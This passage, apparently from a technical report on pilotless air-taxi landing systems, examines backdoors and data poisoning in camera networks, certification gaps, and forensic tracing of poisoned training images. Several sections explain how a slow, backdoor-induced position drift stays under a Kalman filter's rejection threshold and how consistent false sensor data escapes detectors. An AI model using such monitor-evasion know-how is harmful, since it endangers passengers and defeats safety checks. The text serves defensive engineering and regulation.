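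The filter in this design is a version of the Kalman filter. Before it uses a position from the cameras or the satellite receiver, it compares the position with its own prediction. In one direction, a standard test of this kind accepts a measurement if

$$\frac{(z-\hat{z})^2}{P+R} \le t$$

where *z* is the measured position, *ẑ* the predicted one and *t* the threshold. *P* and *R* are the squares of the typical errors of the prediction and the measurement.

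Suppose the prediction is typically wrong by 0.4 metres and the camera by 0.3 metres. *P* + *R* is 0.16 + 0.09, or 0.25. With a threshold of 9, the filter rejects any measurement more than 1.5 metres from the prediction. If a backdoor suddenly shifts the pad's measured position by five metres, the score is 100 and the filter rejects the measurement. If the shift is one metre, the score is 4 and the filter accepts it. The filter then moves its estimate *P*/(*P* + *R*), or 64%, of the way to the measurement, which is 64 centimetres.

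The same calculation accepts larger measurement errors when the prediction is uncertain. At the start of the approach, before the cameras are in use, the estimate may be wrong by several metres, so a measurement error of that size does not look unusual. In the simulations by Veneruso and colleagues, the radar software sometimes paired a reflector with a stronger echo three metres away. The filter used the wrong measurement, and the horizontal error briefly exceeded the limit by a few centimetres.

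### Slow errors and attacks on several sensors

A gradual error can stay below the threshold for the whole descent. Suppose a backdoored network shifts the pad's reported position by five metres over 15 seconds, or 3.3 centimetres per picture. If the filter keeps the weights from the example, its prediction is never more than about five centimetres from the next measurement, because each accepted measurement shifts the prediction in the same direction. The position estimate ends up almost five metres out, and the filter rejects nothing. Inertial sensors would reveal the drift only if the filter's estimate of the aircraft's speed were accurate to better than a third of a metre per second.

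The satellite receiver might not trigger an alarm either. In the simulations by Veneruso and colleagues, its typical horizontal error was 2.5 metres, so a reading five metres from the estimate would be only two typical errors away and would pass the test. With the prediction's typical error still at 0.4 metres, the filter would move its estimate only 2.5% of the way towards that reading, or about 12 centimetres.

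A designer can make slow errors easier to detect by running a second filter without camera data and comparing the two estimates over several seconds. Averaging five satellite readings would reduce the typical error from 2.5 to 1.1 metres if their errors were unrelated. Over a city, the improvement could be much smaller because reflections from the same building can push several readings in the same direction.

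The comparison also fails if an attacker deceives both sides of it. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023) showed in a simulated drone landing that consistent false data from the camera and the other sensors could escape standard detectors. That attack required live access to the data from all the sensors, which poisoning a training set does not provide. The paper also notes that the other sensors would probably expose an attack on the camera images alone, which is a reason to keep those sensors.

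Some errors are hard to correct even when the second sensor has not been compromised. In one simulation by Veneruso and colleagues, a satellite navigation error made the aircraft seem lower and horizontally further from the pad, but left its straight-line distance to the pad unchanged. The radar measured distance well but vertical angles poorly, so it could not fully correct the estimate. The researchers suggest adding a laser altimeter and a 3D model of the city, which would provide the aircraft's height.

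Ghazanfari and colleagues propose a secure architecture for air mobility in the abstract of their survey, but the body catalogues threats and defences for each subsystem. They recommend checking that camera and lidar agree on the geometry of a scene, coding radar and lidar pulses so the receiver can recognise its own echoes, and letting redundant sensors vote. They do not combine these measures into one design or specify which sensor should take priority when sensors disagree. They also note that no standard benchmark tests air mobility perception against bad weather, attacks and faults in several sensors together.

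### When two channels disagree

Disagreement between two channels can show that something is wrong, but not which channel is at fault. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) describes this for two neural networks whose outputs go to a voter. If the networks disagree, the voter can only output "undecided".

Detecting a disagreement between two programs can be enough if the system has a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe the wing-flap control of the Airbus A310, in which two programs ran on different processors. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for a set time, the system disconnected, and the crew could continue the flight and land with backup procedures. A Swedish railway system that compared two programs turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. An air taxi on its final descent has no equivalent of a red signal, so the designer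 has to decide in advance which fallback a disagreement triggers.

Disagreements would also be common if the networks were as inaccurate as the letter classifiers in the experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues. When two of those classifiers were trained on separate data, exactly one of them would have been wrong on about 8% of images. A landing network should be much more accurate, but the designer would still have to measure how often a healthy pair disagrees.

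A third channel can break the tie when two disagree. If three channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently, at least two fail in the same hour about three times in 10 billion hours, which meets the target. But if two of the three are camera networks trained on the same poisoned images, they can outvote a correct radar reading. The voter should therefore give one vote to each independent source of evidence, however many networks process it. A Kalman filter needs the same precaution, because it underestimates its error if it treats two related camera estimates as independent.

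In Veneruso and colleagues' design, satellite navigation would have to provide the third position estimate near the pad. Its typical horizontal error is 2.5 metres, so it could reveal a false pad 20 metres away but not a two-metre shift in the real pad's estimated position.

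## Certification rules and the gap they leave for deliberate attacks

A maker that has separated its suppliers, inspected its networks and added a radar still has to convince a regulator that the aircraft is safe. For conventional software, engineers trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests have exercised all of it. Neither method works for a neural network. Engineers cannot trace its weights to requirements. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that every image exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test image is enough for 100% coverage.

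The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general guidance first, while the FAA is learning from simple applications and plans to generalise later. A joint committee of American and European standards bodies is drafting a common standard. All three efforts deal mainly with unintentional mistakes in data and training.

### Learning assurance for a pad detector

EASA wants learning assurance to do the job that traceable code does in ordinary software. Bezzecchi and colleagues list its main objectives. For a landing-pad detector, the work would go roughly like this:

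1. The maker defines the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the network has to work, such as height, light and visibility.
2. It sets quality requirements for the images and labels, and checks that the dataset meets them and has no critical gaps.
3. It trains the network on the ground, measures its performance on separate images, and calculates how much worse it could do on images it has never seen.
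4. It converts the network for the flight computer and shows that the conversion has not degraded it.
5. It keeps records that link each version of the network to the images and settings that produced it.

Some of this work would hinder an attacker. A careful check of the labels would expose the safe landing pads that Ahmari and colleagues marked "unsafe". EASA also accepts only networks that stop learning before they fly, which rules out the method Huang and colleagues used to poison drones mid-mission.

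Performance tests offer much less protection. With *n* independent test images, a standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a limit that holds with 95% confidence:

$$e_{\text{new}} \le e_{\text{test}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

Here *e*_test is the share of test images that the network gets wrong, and *e*_new is the share it will get wrong on new images of the same kind. With 10,000 test images and 1% errors, the limit on *e*_new is about 2.2%. This limit holds only if the new images come from the same mix as the test images, and an attacker breaks that condition by adding a trigger.

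Choosing different test images does not solve this. Images from an untouched source would not contain the trigger, and the images that do contain it in the poisoned collection would have false labels. Suppose 30% of the test images carry a chessboard and a false label. A network that ignores the chessboard and classifies every pad correctly would score 70%, while a perfectly backdoored network would score 100%.

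Checking the dataset for gaps can also miss a backdoor. EASA expects evidence that the data leaves no unsafe gap in the operational design domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the agency suggests dividing the range of conditions into small boxes and examining the data in each. Six conditions with ten intervals each make a million boxes. A manufacturer could have data in every box and still deploy a backdoored network, because the presence of a trigger, such as a chessboard beside the landing pad, is not one of the six conditions.

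### What EASA has proposed

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that could eventually apply throughout aviation. AVweb reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

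EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from design assurance levels, which depend on the consequences of a failure. Daedalean's camera-based landing system, one of EASA's worked examples, is Level 1A, the lowest grade of assistance, according to AIN (2024). A similar network landing a pilotless air taxi would be Level 3, which NPA 2025-07 does not cover because it is limited to systems that assist people or work with them.

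EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that the proposal includes "requirements for data traceability, independence between data sets, quality controls" and continuing verification. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* also quotes the agency as saying it would initially limit the criticality of AI systems and allow model updates only through documented changes. Traceability would help against poisoning if the records identified the camera crew and the labeller. Independence between datasets normally means that no image appears in both the training and the test set, so a maker could satisfy that requirement by splitting one poisoned collection in two.

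In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets, and how they will detect cyber threats after a system enters service, but the paper does not mention poisoning by name. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking project list the EU's information security rules for aviation organisations among the related regulations, so the second proposal could connect the project to those rules.

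EASA's concept paper goes further, but it is not binding; it sets out what the agency expects to require later. Issue 2, published in March 2024, already included a section on information security and a way to scale the security objectives to the risk. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds Level 3 systems, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent, so it is the first version to cover pilotless landing.

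According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarises the opening chapters of Issue 3, applicants must always carry out safety, security and ethics assessments in full, while the depth of most other work depends on the system's level and criticality. A maker therefore could not skip the security assessment by arguing that its detector has a minor role. But it could list poisoning as a threat, sign its images, run a spectral filter and call the threat controlled, even though that filter missed most poisoned images with correct labels in published tests. To reject such an assessment consistently, a regulator would need agreed measures, such as a maximum attack success rate for a stated number of altered images.

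### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety sets out principles, not detailed certification rules. An applicant proposes a specific use, then agrees with the FAA in an "issue paper" on what evidence will count. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe how Collins did this for a compact neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a computationally intensive algorithm. The function is level D, the lowest level with any safety effect, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

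Collins described the network, its intended operating conditions, and its training data and process, and submitted test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy the existing requirements for several types of equipment. The network had to meet the same assurance level as conventional software in that role.

This is a useful precedent for learning assurance, but not for defence against attacks. A poisoned adviser might recommend a wasteful altitude, and the pilot could ignore it. Engineers could also check a suspicious label by recomputing it with the older algorithm, but no such algorithm exists for photographs of landing pads.

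The FAA's plans for later applications fit backdoors better in one respect. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency worries about the joint standard's emphasis on how developers build a network, and wants evidence about the network that actually flies. It has named six characteristics for applicants to turn into requirements:

- Precision is how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data.
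- Behaviour covers intended outputs inside the operational design domain and unintended ones outside it.
- Expected error is a statistical estimate of the error in use.
- Level of confidence is a statistical measure of how good the output is.
- Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- Data completeness means that the data covers all valid inputs.

Evidence about the deployed network could expose a backdoor that came with a downloaded model or appeared during conversion, even if the maker's records were perfect. A search for triggers on the converted network would fit under sensitivity. The definition of behaviour is less helpful because it links unintended outputs to inputs outside the domain. A landing pad seen from 30 metres on a clear day is inside any sensible domain, even if someone has painted a chessboard next to it as a trigger.

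The European approach focuses more on the data than the American one, which focuses more on the finished product. Altering labels leaves more evidence in the dataset, while tampering with the conversion software leaves evidence only in the product, so a manufacturer facing both attacks would need evidence from both the dataset and the product.

### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

The draft standard has two numbers because EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing it together. They set up their joint committee in 2019 with members from industry, universities and the regulators. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, a 2025 paper on computer hardware for neural networks, predicts that regulators will recognise the standard as a means of compliance, so that a maker who follows it will have met the corresponding rules.

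SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the draft standard as of August 2025. The draft's central idea is the machine learning constituent, a bundle of one or more models and the data processing they need, which engineers assure as a single unit. In a landing system, the constituent might contain the pad detector and the software that resizes its images, while the autopilot would stay under the existing software standard.

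Conventional development follows a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. The draft adds another V, making the process a W. One V covers the model's data, training and checks, and the other covers its implementation and integration into the aircraft. Between the two, the maker must show that the implemented network still performs like the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can check this only after integrating the network into the wider system.

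The draft applies to aircraft with and without crew, and to ground equipment for air traffic management, but it covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. Before using it, a maker must carry out a functional hazard assessment to determine what could happen if the function failed. If the result calls for level A or B, the maker cannot use the draft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee has not agreed on initial guidance for those levels.

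Information security was also out of scope. The committee had approved a subgroup on it only in July 2025, and the subgroup was still writing its charter. It planned to look for gaps in existing security guidance and make recommendations for AI. The draft also treats failures of sensors, graphics processors and memory as random, which leaves out chips that someone has tampered with.

The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, but missed that date. In June, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. In late October, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still showed a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The word "guidelines" in the standard's title has been changed to "considerations". Reports with use cases and supporting information are due in mid-2027.

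The committee is also drafting a separate report assessing "information security concerns" for AI in aviation, with a target date of 31 December. It took a similar first step for safety when it published a statement of concerns in 2021, and more than five years later the safety standard is still unfinished. Work on security may go faster because much of the groundwork exists. But a report on concerns will not define how much protection is enough, and the committee's list of planned documents includes no security standard.

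### Rules for aircraft security and for organisations

Aviation already has security standards for aircraft systems. DO-326A, known in Europe as ED-202A, sets out the process, and DO-356A, or ED-203A, provides the methods. Under these standards, engineers identify threats to the aircraft and assign security assurance levels to the protections, with level 3 for the most severe threats. EASA recognises both standards as a way to meet its cybersecurity rule for large aeroplanes. The standards would help protect the computer that runs a pad detector, the network file stored on it and the connection that delivers updates.

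None of this stops a poisoned training photograph, because its effect is already in the network's weights when the maker signs the file. An engineer could extend the same threat analysis to the survey flights and the labelling firm, but the two standards were developed to secure aircraft and their equipment, not image collections.

The EU's Part-IS rules come closer to covering the training process because they apply to organisations. Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* explains that each organisation needs a system for managing information security risks to aviation safety. The rules have applied since 16 October 2025 to designers, manufacturers and airports, and since 22 February 2026 to operators, maintenance organisations and others. An air taxi maker in Europe therefore has to protect its training servers if someone could endanger flights by tampering with them.

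Part-IS does not define a clean dataset. Firms that draw boxes around landing pads in images and websites that host pre-trained networks usually have no aviation approval for a regulator to inspect or withdraw, so the maker has to control these suppliers through contracts and its own checks. An auditor can verify that the maker has a procedure for this, but checking the procedure cannot establish whether 50 images in a purchased dataset contain a trigger.

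### How the AI Act reaches an aircraft

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, explicitly covers poisoning through both altered training data and tampered pre-trained components. A draft standard based on this wording, described in iTeh's *prEN 18282*, calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve such attacks where appropriate. It is also meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a protection achieves its goal, which a regulator assessing a pad detector would need.

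Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, because aviation has its own safety law. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that new aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, which covers data poisoning. EASA responded with NPA 2025-07. The poisoning requirement will bind air taxi makers only once aviation rules that include it are in force, and only in the form those rules give it.

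The Act's own dates have been changing. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the Act and the aviation regulation. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start only after it had confirmed that supporting standards were available. Mondaq reports that the European Parliament preferred fixed dates, with 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products, a year later than the Act originally set. For air taxis, the schedule depends more on EASA's second proposal, which must turn the general specifications into rules for aircraft.

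### The 2024 warning, tested

In February 2024, a committee of the Aerospace Industries Association, the main US aerospace trade group, warned that standards bodies were preparing for accidents but ignoring attacks. The committee's chair came from GE Aerospace and its vice-chair from Boeing. Its paper, *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), states that "current guidance does not provide any protection against data poisoning". It adds that existing software and security standards would be insufficient on their own, and that ground software has no equivalent security standard. This gap would affect both a vertiport's radar network and the computers that train the detector.

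The association wanted the first issue of the joint standard to cover security. It argued that otherwise makers might be unable to show that their systems are secure, and regulators could not then approve them.

General guidance on AI security has since improved. *AI Data Security* (IC3, 2025), from the US and allied governments, covers the protection of training data, and Australian guidance on AI supply chains (ASD, 2025) includes poisoning among the risks buyers should ask about. *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on ETSI EN 304 223, which covers poisoning and has 13 principles that run from design to the end of a system's life. Air taxi makers can use any of these documents today, but none was written for aircraft or links the amount of protection to the severity of a crash.

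In aviation, the warning still largely holds. EASA's concept paper now calls for a security assessment of every AI application, and Part-IS requires makers to manage the risk. But the joint standard is still a draft. Its August 2025 version left out security, which the committee has put in a separate report. A maker seeking approval for a pad detector at the end of 2026 would have to propose its own measures against poisoning and persuade the regulator that they were good enough.

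### Failure rates and attackers

Writing poisoning into the joint standard is difficult partly because safety and security engineers measure risk differently. Suppose a network reports a false pad once in 10,000 flight hours for ordinary reasons, and an independent monitor misses one such error in 100,000. A safety engineer multiplies the two and gets one dangerous error in a billion hours, which meets the target for catastrophic conditions. For an attack, the same calculation would be

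$$P = \lambda \, s \, m$$

where *λ* is the number of attacked landings per flight hour, *s* the chance that the trigger works and *m* the chance that the monitor misses the result. If *s* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.1, meeting the target requires fewer than one attacked landing in about 90 million flight hours.

No accident record exists from which to estimate *λ*. Unlike the wear rate of a motor, *λ* is not a stable property of the aircraft, and it can be zero for years and then rise to one per landing at a vertiport the day somebody paints the trigger there. It also depends on the defences, since an attacker who learns that the monitor is weak in low sun will wait until evening to attack.

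A security engineer's analysis does not use *λ*. It lists the ways someone could cause the failure and grades each by what it requires, such as time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment. Bribing a labeller might take little skill and a few days, while altering the conversion software to plant a backdoor might take a team of experts and months of access. The more severe the result and the easier the route, the stronger the protection has to be, so the labelling firm would need attention first. These grades help set priorities, but engineers cannot multiply a grade such as "moderate effort" by a figure such as one in 100,000.

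The two methods are closer for ordinary software than this suggests. Safety engineers use design assurance levels instead of failure rates for design errors, much as security engineers use security assurance levels. In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed network the same way, as software that is either correct or not.

But the presentation also equates safety in machine learning with an acceptable error rate, and a trigger changes that rate. For the landing-pad network of Ahmari and colleagues, a safety calculation based on clean images would no longer be valid once someone placed a chessboard on the pad. An attack could also invalidate the assumption that two channels fail independently if one supplier has access to both.

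A workable compromise is to assume that an attack has succeeded instead of estimating how often attacks happen. The safety analysis establishes how severe the outcome could be, and the security analysis shows that every route to it is difficult enough for that severity. Tests then measure how often the complete aircraft would still land safely with a poisoned network on board. This probability depends on the design rather than on the attacker's plans, at least for the attacks tested.

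### A combined argument for one landing

An example landing system has a level C camera network, a rule-based channel that uses radar and satellite navigation, a monitor that compares the two, and a fallback that lands the aircraft using a coded marker. Its maker needs every claim in the table to show that someone who poisons one supplier's images cannot make the aircraft land off the pad.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What is missing |
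|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the worst result of a false pad position | Functional hazard assessment | An agreed rule that the assessment must use the worst error an attacker could choose |
| No supplier can reach both channels | Signed data, contracts, Part-IS audits | A grade for how difficult each route has to be |
| A few altered images do not create a working backdoor | Filter tests and provable bounds | Results for position labels and landing images |
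| The file that flies contains no trigger that a search can find | Trigger reconstruction on the converted network | Detection rates for networks that output positions |
| The monitor reacts while the aircraft can still climb away | Simulated and real approaches with a poisoned network | Any published test of this kind |
| The other channel stays accurate during the attack | Landings in which the camera gives false positions | A sufficiently precise second position in the last 50 metres |
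| The fallback can land without the network | Conventional development to level A | A marker or beacon at every pad, including the alternates |

The hazard assessment and the fallback rely on established engineering, and an auditor can check the separation of suppliers by inspecting paperwork. For the claims about the network itself, in the middle of the table, the maker would have to extrapolate from results on classifiers of small photographs and road signs.

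The most useful addition would be to test the monitor and the second channel together, which takes far less data than demonstrating the one-in-a-billion target. The maker could plant backdoors in copies of its own network and fly simulated approaches with the trigger in view. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 attacked approaches without an off-pad touchdown would show that fewer than about 1% of such attacks succeed. Multiplying separate miss rates for the monitor and the radar would not be a safe substitute for this test, because both might miss the same slow drift.

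The result would apply only to the kinds of trigger and error in the test, so a different team that knows how the monitor works should design them. The experiments of Ahmari and colleagues and of Veneruso and colleagues come close to such a test, but neither put a poisoned network in control of a landing. A regulator would also have to decide whether 1% is low enough. That might be acceptable if the attack requires months of inside access, but hardly if it requires only a bribe and some paint.

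### Whether the level limits already contain the risk

SAE International and EUROCAE argue that the draft's restrictions keep the novelty of machine learning from becoming a danger to the aircraft. Their argument also has force against attacks, because a hazard assessment starts from the effect of a wrong output, whatever caused it. If the worst effect of any output from a level C network is a major failure condition, which does not kill anyone, then a backdoor cannot kill anyone through that network, even if the maker never finds the trigger or learns that it exists.

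That conclusion depends on how thoroughly engineers consider the ways the output could be wrong. They may assume that a pilot will notice an absurd pad position, or that an error will last only a few frames. A backdoor can produce a plausible error that lasts for the whole descent and appears only when the battery is low. It can also affect every aircraft at a vertiport on the same afternoon, whereas engineers usually analyze safety one aircraft at a time.

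Supporters of pilotless flight, by contrast, complain that the limits exclude the function they need. A network that decided alone where to land would be level A, and EASA initially accepts no learned components at level A or B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it also does not assign a network a lower level merely because the network is part of a larger system. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve systems that act under human oversight before 2035, or systems that humans cannot override before 2050. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to keep sole authority over decisions.

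According to the mefby post, Issue 3 of EASA's concept paper could allow a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall to qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A landing aid that prevents many ordinary accidents might qualify. But the safety record used to justify the lower level would come from flights without an attacker, and a poisoned network would build up the same good record until its trigger appeared.

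Research also concentrates on the permitted levels. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a runway sign classifier designed for level C and two approaches to certifying low-criticality systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report published in June, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such technology with confidence.

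A designer can try to work within the limits by pairing a level C network with a conventional level A channel that catches every catastrophic error, if the regulator accepts that the two are independent. This is plausible for locating the pad, because the level A channel can use reflectors, coded markers and satellite navigation. The network would then make landings more precise or possible in more kinds of weather, while the level A channel kept them safe.

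A person or a loose cable on the pad is much harder to handle, because no rule-based camera software can recognise every obstacle. Lidar or radar could detect that something is there, and the aircraft could refuse to land on anything but an empty, flat surface. That would replace an unsolved recognition problem with a simpler measurement, but cause many unnecessary diversions for puddles, snow and plastic bags. If the operator cannot accept those diversions, the learned detector has to decide which objects are harmless, and a wrong decision can kill someone. The pilotless aircraft then depends on a level A network, for which the draft standard has no guidance.

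## Recovering a fleet after a tampered model is found

Suppose an operator flies 100 pilotless air taxis over one city, all with the same landing pad detector. On a clear afternoon, one of them lands four metres from the centre of the pad. Nobody is hurt, and no monitor raises an alarm. The next day, a second aircraft does the same thing at that vertiport. While the rest of the fleet is still flying, the operator has to find out whether the cause is glare, a faulty camera or a backdoor.

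### What the aircraft has to record

Conventional flight recorders store values such as height, speed and control positions. These would show that the aircraft drifted, but not why the network got the landing pad's position wrong. To find out why, investigators have to rerun the same network on the same images.

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Camera images, before and after resizing | Whether the error repeats on the ground, and what was in view |
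| Fingerprint of the network file | Whether the aircraft flew the approved version |
| Position and confidence for each frame | Whether the error was steady or flickering |
| Monitor scores, including those below the alarm threshold | How close the monitors came to an alarm |
| Positions from the other sensors | Whether only the camera channel was wrong |

A steady, confident error is more typical of a backdoor than of glare. But networks can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar scenes, so confidence is only a hint of tampering.

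An uncompressed colour image of three million pixels takes 9 megabytes, so a 30-second descent at ten frames a second produces 2.7 gigabytes. The same frames shrunk to 224 pixels square take 45 megabytes. An aircraft could therefore keep the small versions for months and the full images for a few days. Ordinary video compression would save more space, but it changes pixel values and could erase a faint trigger.

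Alarms are a poor way to choose which full images to keep, because a successful backdoor may not cause any. A ground camera could measure where each aircraft stops, and the operator could save the full images from every landing more than a metre off target. Issue 2 of EASA's non-binding concept paper has a section on explaining an AI system's behaviour after operations.

### Backdoor or ordinary error

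Engineers first replay the recorded images through the approved network on the ground. If its outputs differ from the recorded ones, the engineers should suspect the flight computer or an altered file. If the network repeats the error, they can cover parts of the image one at a time to find what causes it. If the error disappears when they cover a painted pattern beside the pad, the pattern caused it, but it could be a planted trigger, a natural one or an adversarial patch. The engineers need the training data to tell these apart.

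Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, trace a wrong answer back to the poisoned examples behind it. Their software needs the exact input, the wrong answer, the network and the full training set. It estimates how each training example affects the network's weights and uses this to sort the examples into two groups. It then briefly retrains the network to forget one group. The group counts as innocent if

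$$\ell(F^-(x),y) \le \ell(F(x),y)$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the wrong answer, *F* the original network and *F*⁻ the network after forgetting. The loss *ℓ* is low when the network assigns a high probability to the wrong answer. The software sets aside the groups it clears and splits the rest again until it can clear no more examples.

In one CIFAR-10 test, the model's average loss on the attacker's answer was 0.09, which corresponds to about 91% confidence in that answer. Forgetting an innocent group lowered the loss to 0.02 (98% confidence), while forgetting a poisoned group raised it to 6.91 (0.1% confidence).

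Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples the software flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all poisoned examples. A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. The test closest to a painted pattern used real eyeglasses as the trigger in a set of 762 face photographs. In that test, the software found 97.1% of the poisoned photographs, compared with 67.4% for spectral signatures.

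The same method can recognise an ordinary error. Such an error usually depends on much of what the network has learned, so forgetting either group changes it. If the first round clears neither group, the software rules out poisoning as the cause. It did so correctly for all the ordinary errors that Shan and colleagues tried, 100 for each of five datasets, and for adversarial images from four kinds of attack. By the 3/*n* rule, it would wrongly attribute fewer than about 0.6% of similar ordinary errors to poisoning.

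The method would need changes before investigators could use it on the landing deviation. It represents "no knowledge" as equal probabilities for all classes, which does not apply to position estimates. It also cannot find poisoned images that the maker never had, such as those used to plant a backdoor in a downloaded network. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might stage a failure to frame an innocent supplier, so they want reliable provenance records and human confirmation before anyone acts on an accusation.

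### What newer tracing methods add

*Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a single affected image. It estimates how much each training image influenced the wrong answer, then blurs, rotates or recolours the affected image and gives it a random label. The influence of poisoned images then drops almost every time, while the influence of clean images shows no clear trend. Retraining without the flagged images cut the attack success rate below 5% in all six tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

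However, only 2.1% to 37.3% of the flagged images were poisoned. In one CIFAR-10 test, the method flagged about 97 of the 500 poisoned images and about 2,800 clean ones. Removing the flagged images stopped the attack completely, but removing only the other 403 poisoned images had no effect, so the flagged poisoned images had done nearly all the damage.

A list of flagged images that is 97% clean cannot identify the source of the poisoning by itself, but provenance records can make it useful. If all 500 poisoned images had come from one supplier that provided nothing else, the method would have flagged 19% of that supplier's images and about 6% of everyone else's. Images from several failures also help, so the recording from the second landing is worth having. On a set of larger photographs with a patch trigger, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 49% with one affected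 image to 67% with five.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) describes a method that ranks training images by how much more uncertain a model's answer would become without them. In a CIFAR-10 test with 50 poisoned images to find for each backdoor failure, the best version of the method found all of them, while TRAK, an established tracing method, found 0.9%. A simple search for training images with similar features found 98.5%, so the trigger may have been easy to trace. The method treats class labels as numbers, which might make it easier to adapt to models that predict positions, but Tailor and colleagues tested it only on classifiers.

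If several operators trained the detector together through federated learning, nobody can search all the training images for poisoned ones, because each operator keeps its own. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace a failure to the participants responsible instead.

### Why one model grounds every aircraft

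The operator has to act before the full investigation is finished. After the first deviation, it can close that pad to camera-guided landings. Once the replay suggests that the painted pattern caused the deviation, the operator has to assume the same pattern could appear at any vertiport and mislead any of the 100 aircraft.

Every aircraft carries an identical copy of the backdoor, so mechanics cannot return part of the fleet to service by inspecting aircraft one by one. That approach works for wear because wear usually affects aircraft at different times.

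Aircraft already in the air have to land without the suspect network. Suppose 40 are flying, and four vertiports have coded markers and can each accept a landing every two minutes. Landing them all would take 20 minutes, longer than the EH216-S can fly at full speed. If every aircraft kept seven minutes of flight time in reserve, the four sites could land only 14 in time. The operator would therefore have to keep no more than 14 aircraft in the air at once, even on ordinary days.

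Staged updates would expose fewer aircraft to a new fault. If five aircraft receive a new network first and each makes 20 landings a day, they complete 1,400 landings in two weeks. If something that occurs naturally on one landing in 1,000 triggers an error, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-0.999^{1400}\approx 75\%$$

A trial of the update will not expose a backdoor if its trigger is a pattern the attacker has not yet painted. The attacker can wait to paint it until the whole fleet has the update.

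Flying two different networks permanently, each on half the fleet, would offer more protection. If they shared no data, suppliers or training software, one compromise would ground only 50 aircraft. The other 50 would also help with diagnosis, because they would land normally at the same pad. But the maker would have to develop and certify both networks.

### Going back, retraining or forgetting

The maker has three ways to replace or repair the network.

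| Repair | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier approved version | A version trained before the poison arrived | Old faults return |
| Retrain without the suspect data | Removal of the images that sustain the backdoor | The new network needs approval |
| Make the network forget the data | A list of poisoned images and a method that works on them | Results are unreliable, and the changed network needs approval |

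Restoring an earlier version of the model is the fastest option, and airlines have done the same with conventional software. In November 2025, Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data on some A320-family aircraft. EASA ordered operators to correct the affected computers before the next flight. Most of the about 6,000 aircraft involved needed only the previous software version, which airlines reinstalled within days.

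Returning to an older landing pad detector is safe only if that version was trained before the poisoned data was added. Makers tend to add new images to old ones, so several versions may have been trained on images from the same poisoned survey flight. Provenance records would show which versions used them. The maker also has to have kept the old model file and its approval evidence, and the aircraft has to accept the file. Secure update systems often reject old versions because attackers use them to bring back known weaknesses, so the maker would need a signed exception.

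Machine unlearning aims to make a trained network behave as if it had never seen certain data, using a fraction of the computation that retraining takes. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on a CIFAR-10 image classifier and on a language model that judged film reviews, with 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data poisoned. The methods were given a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original training computation. No method consistently matched full retraining.

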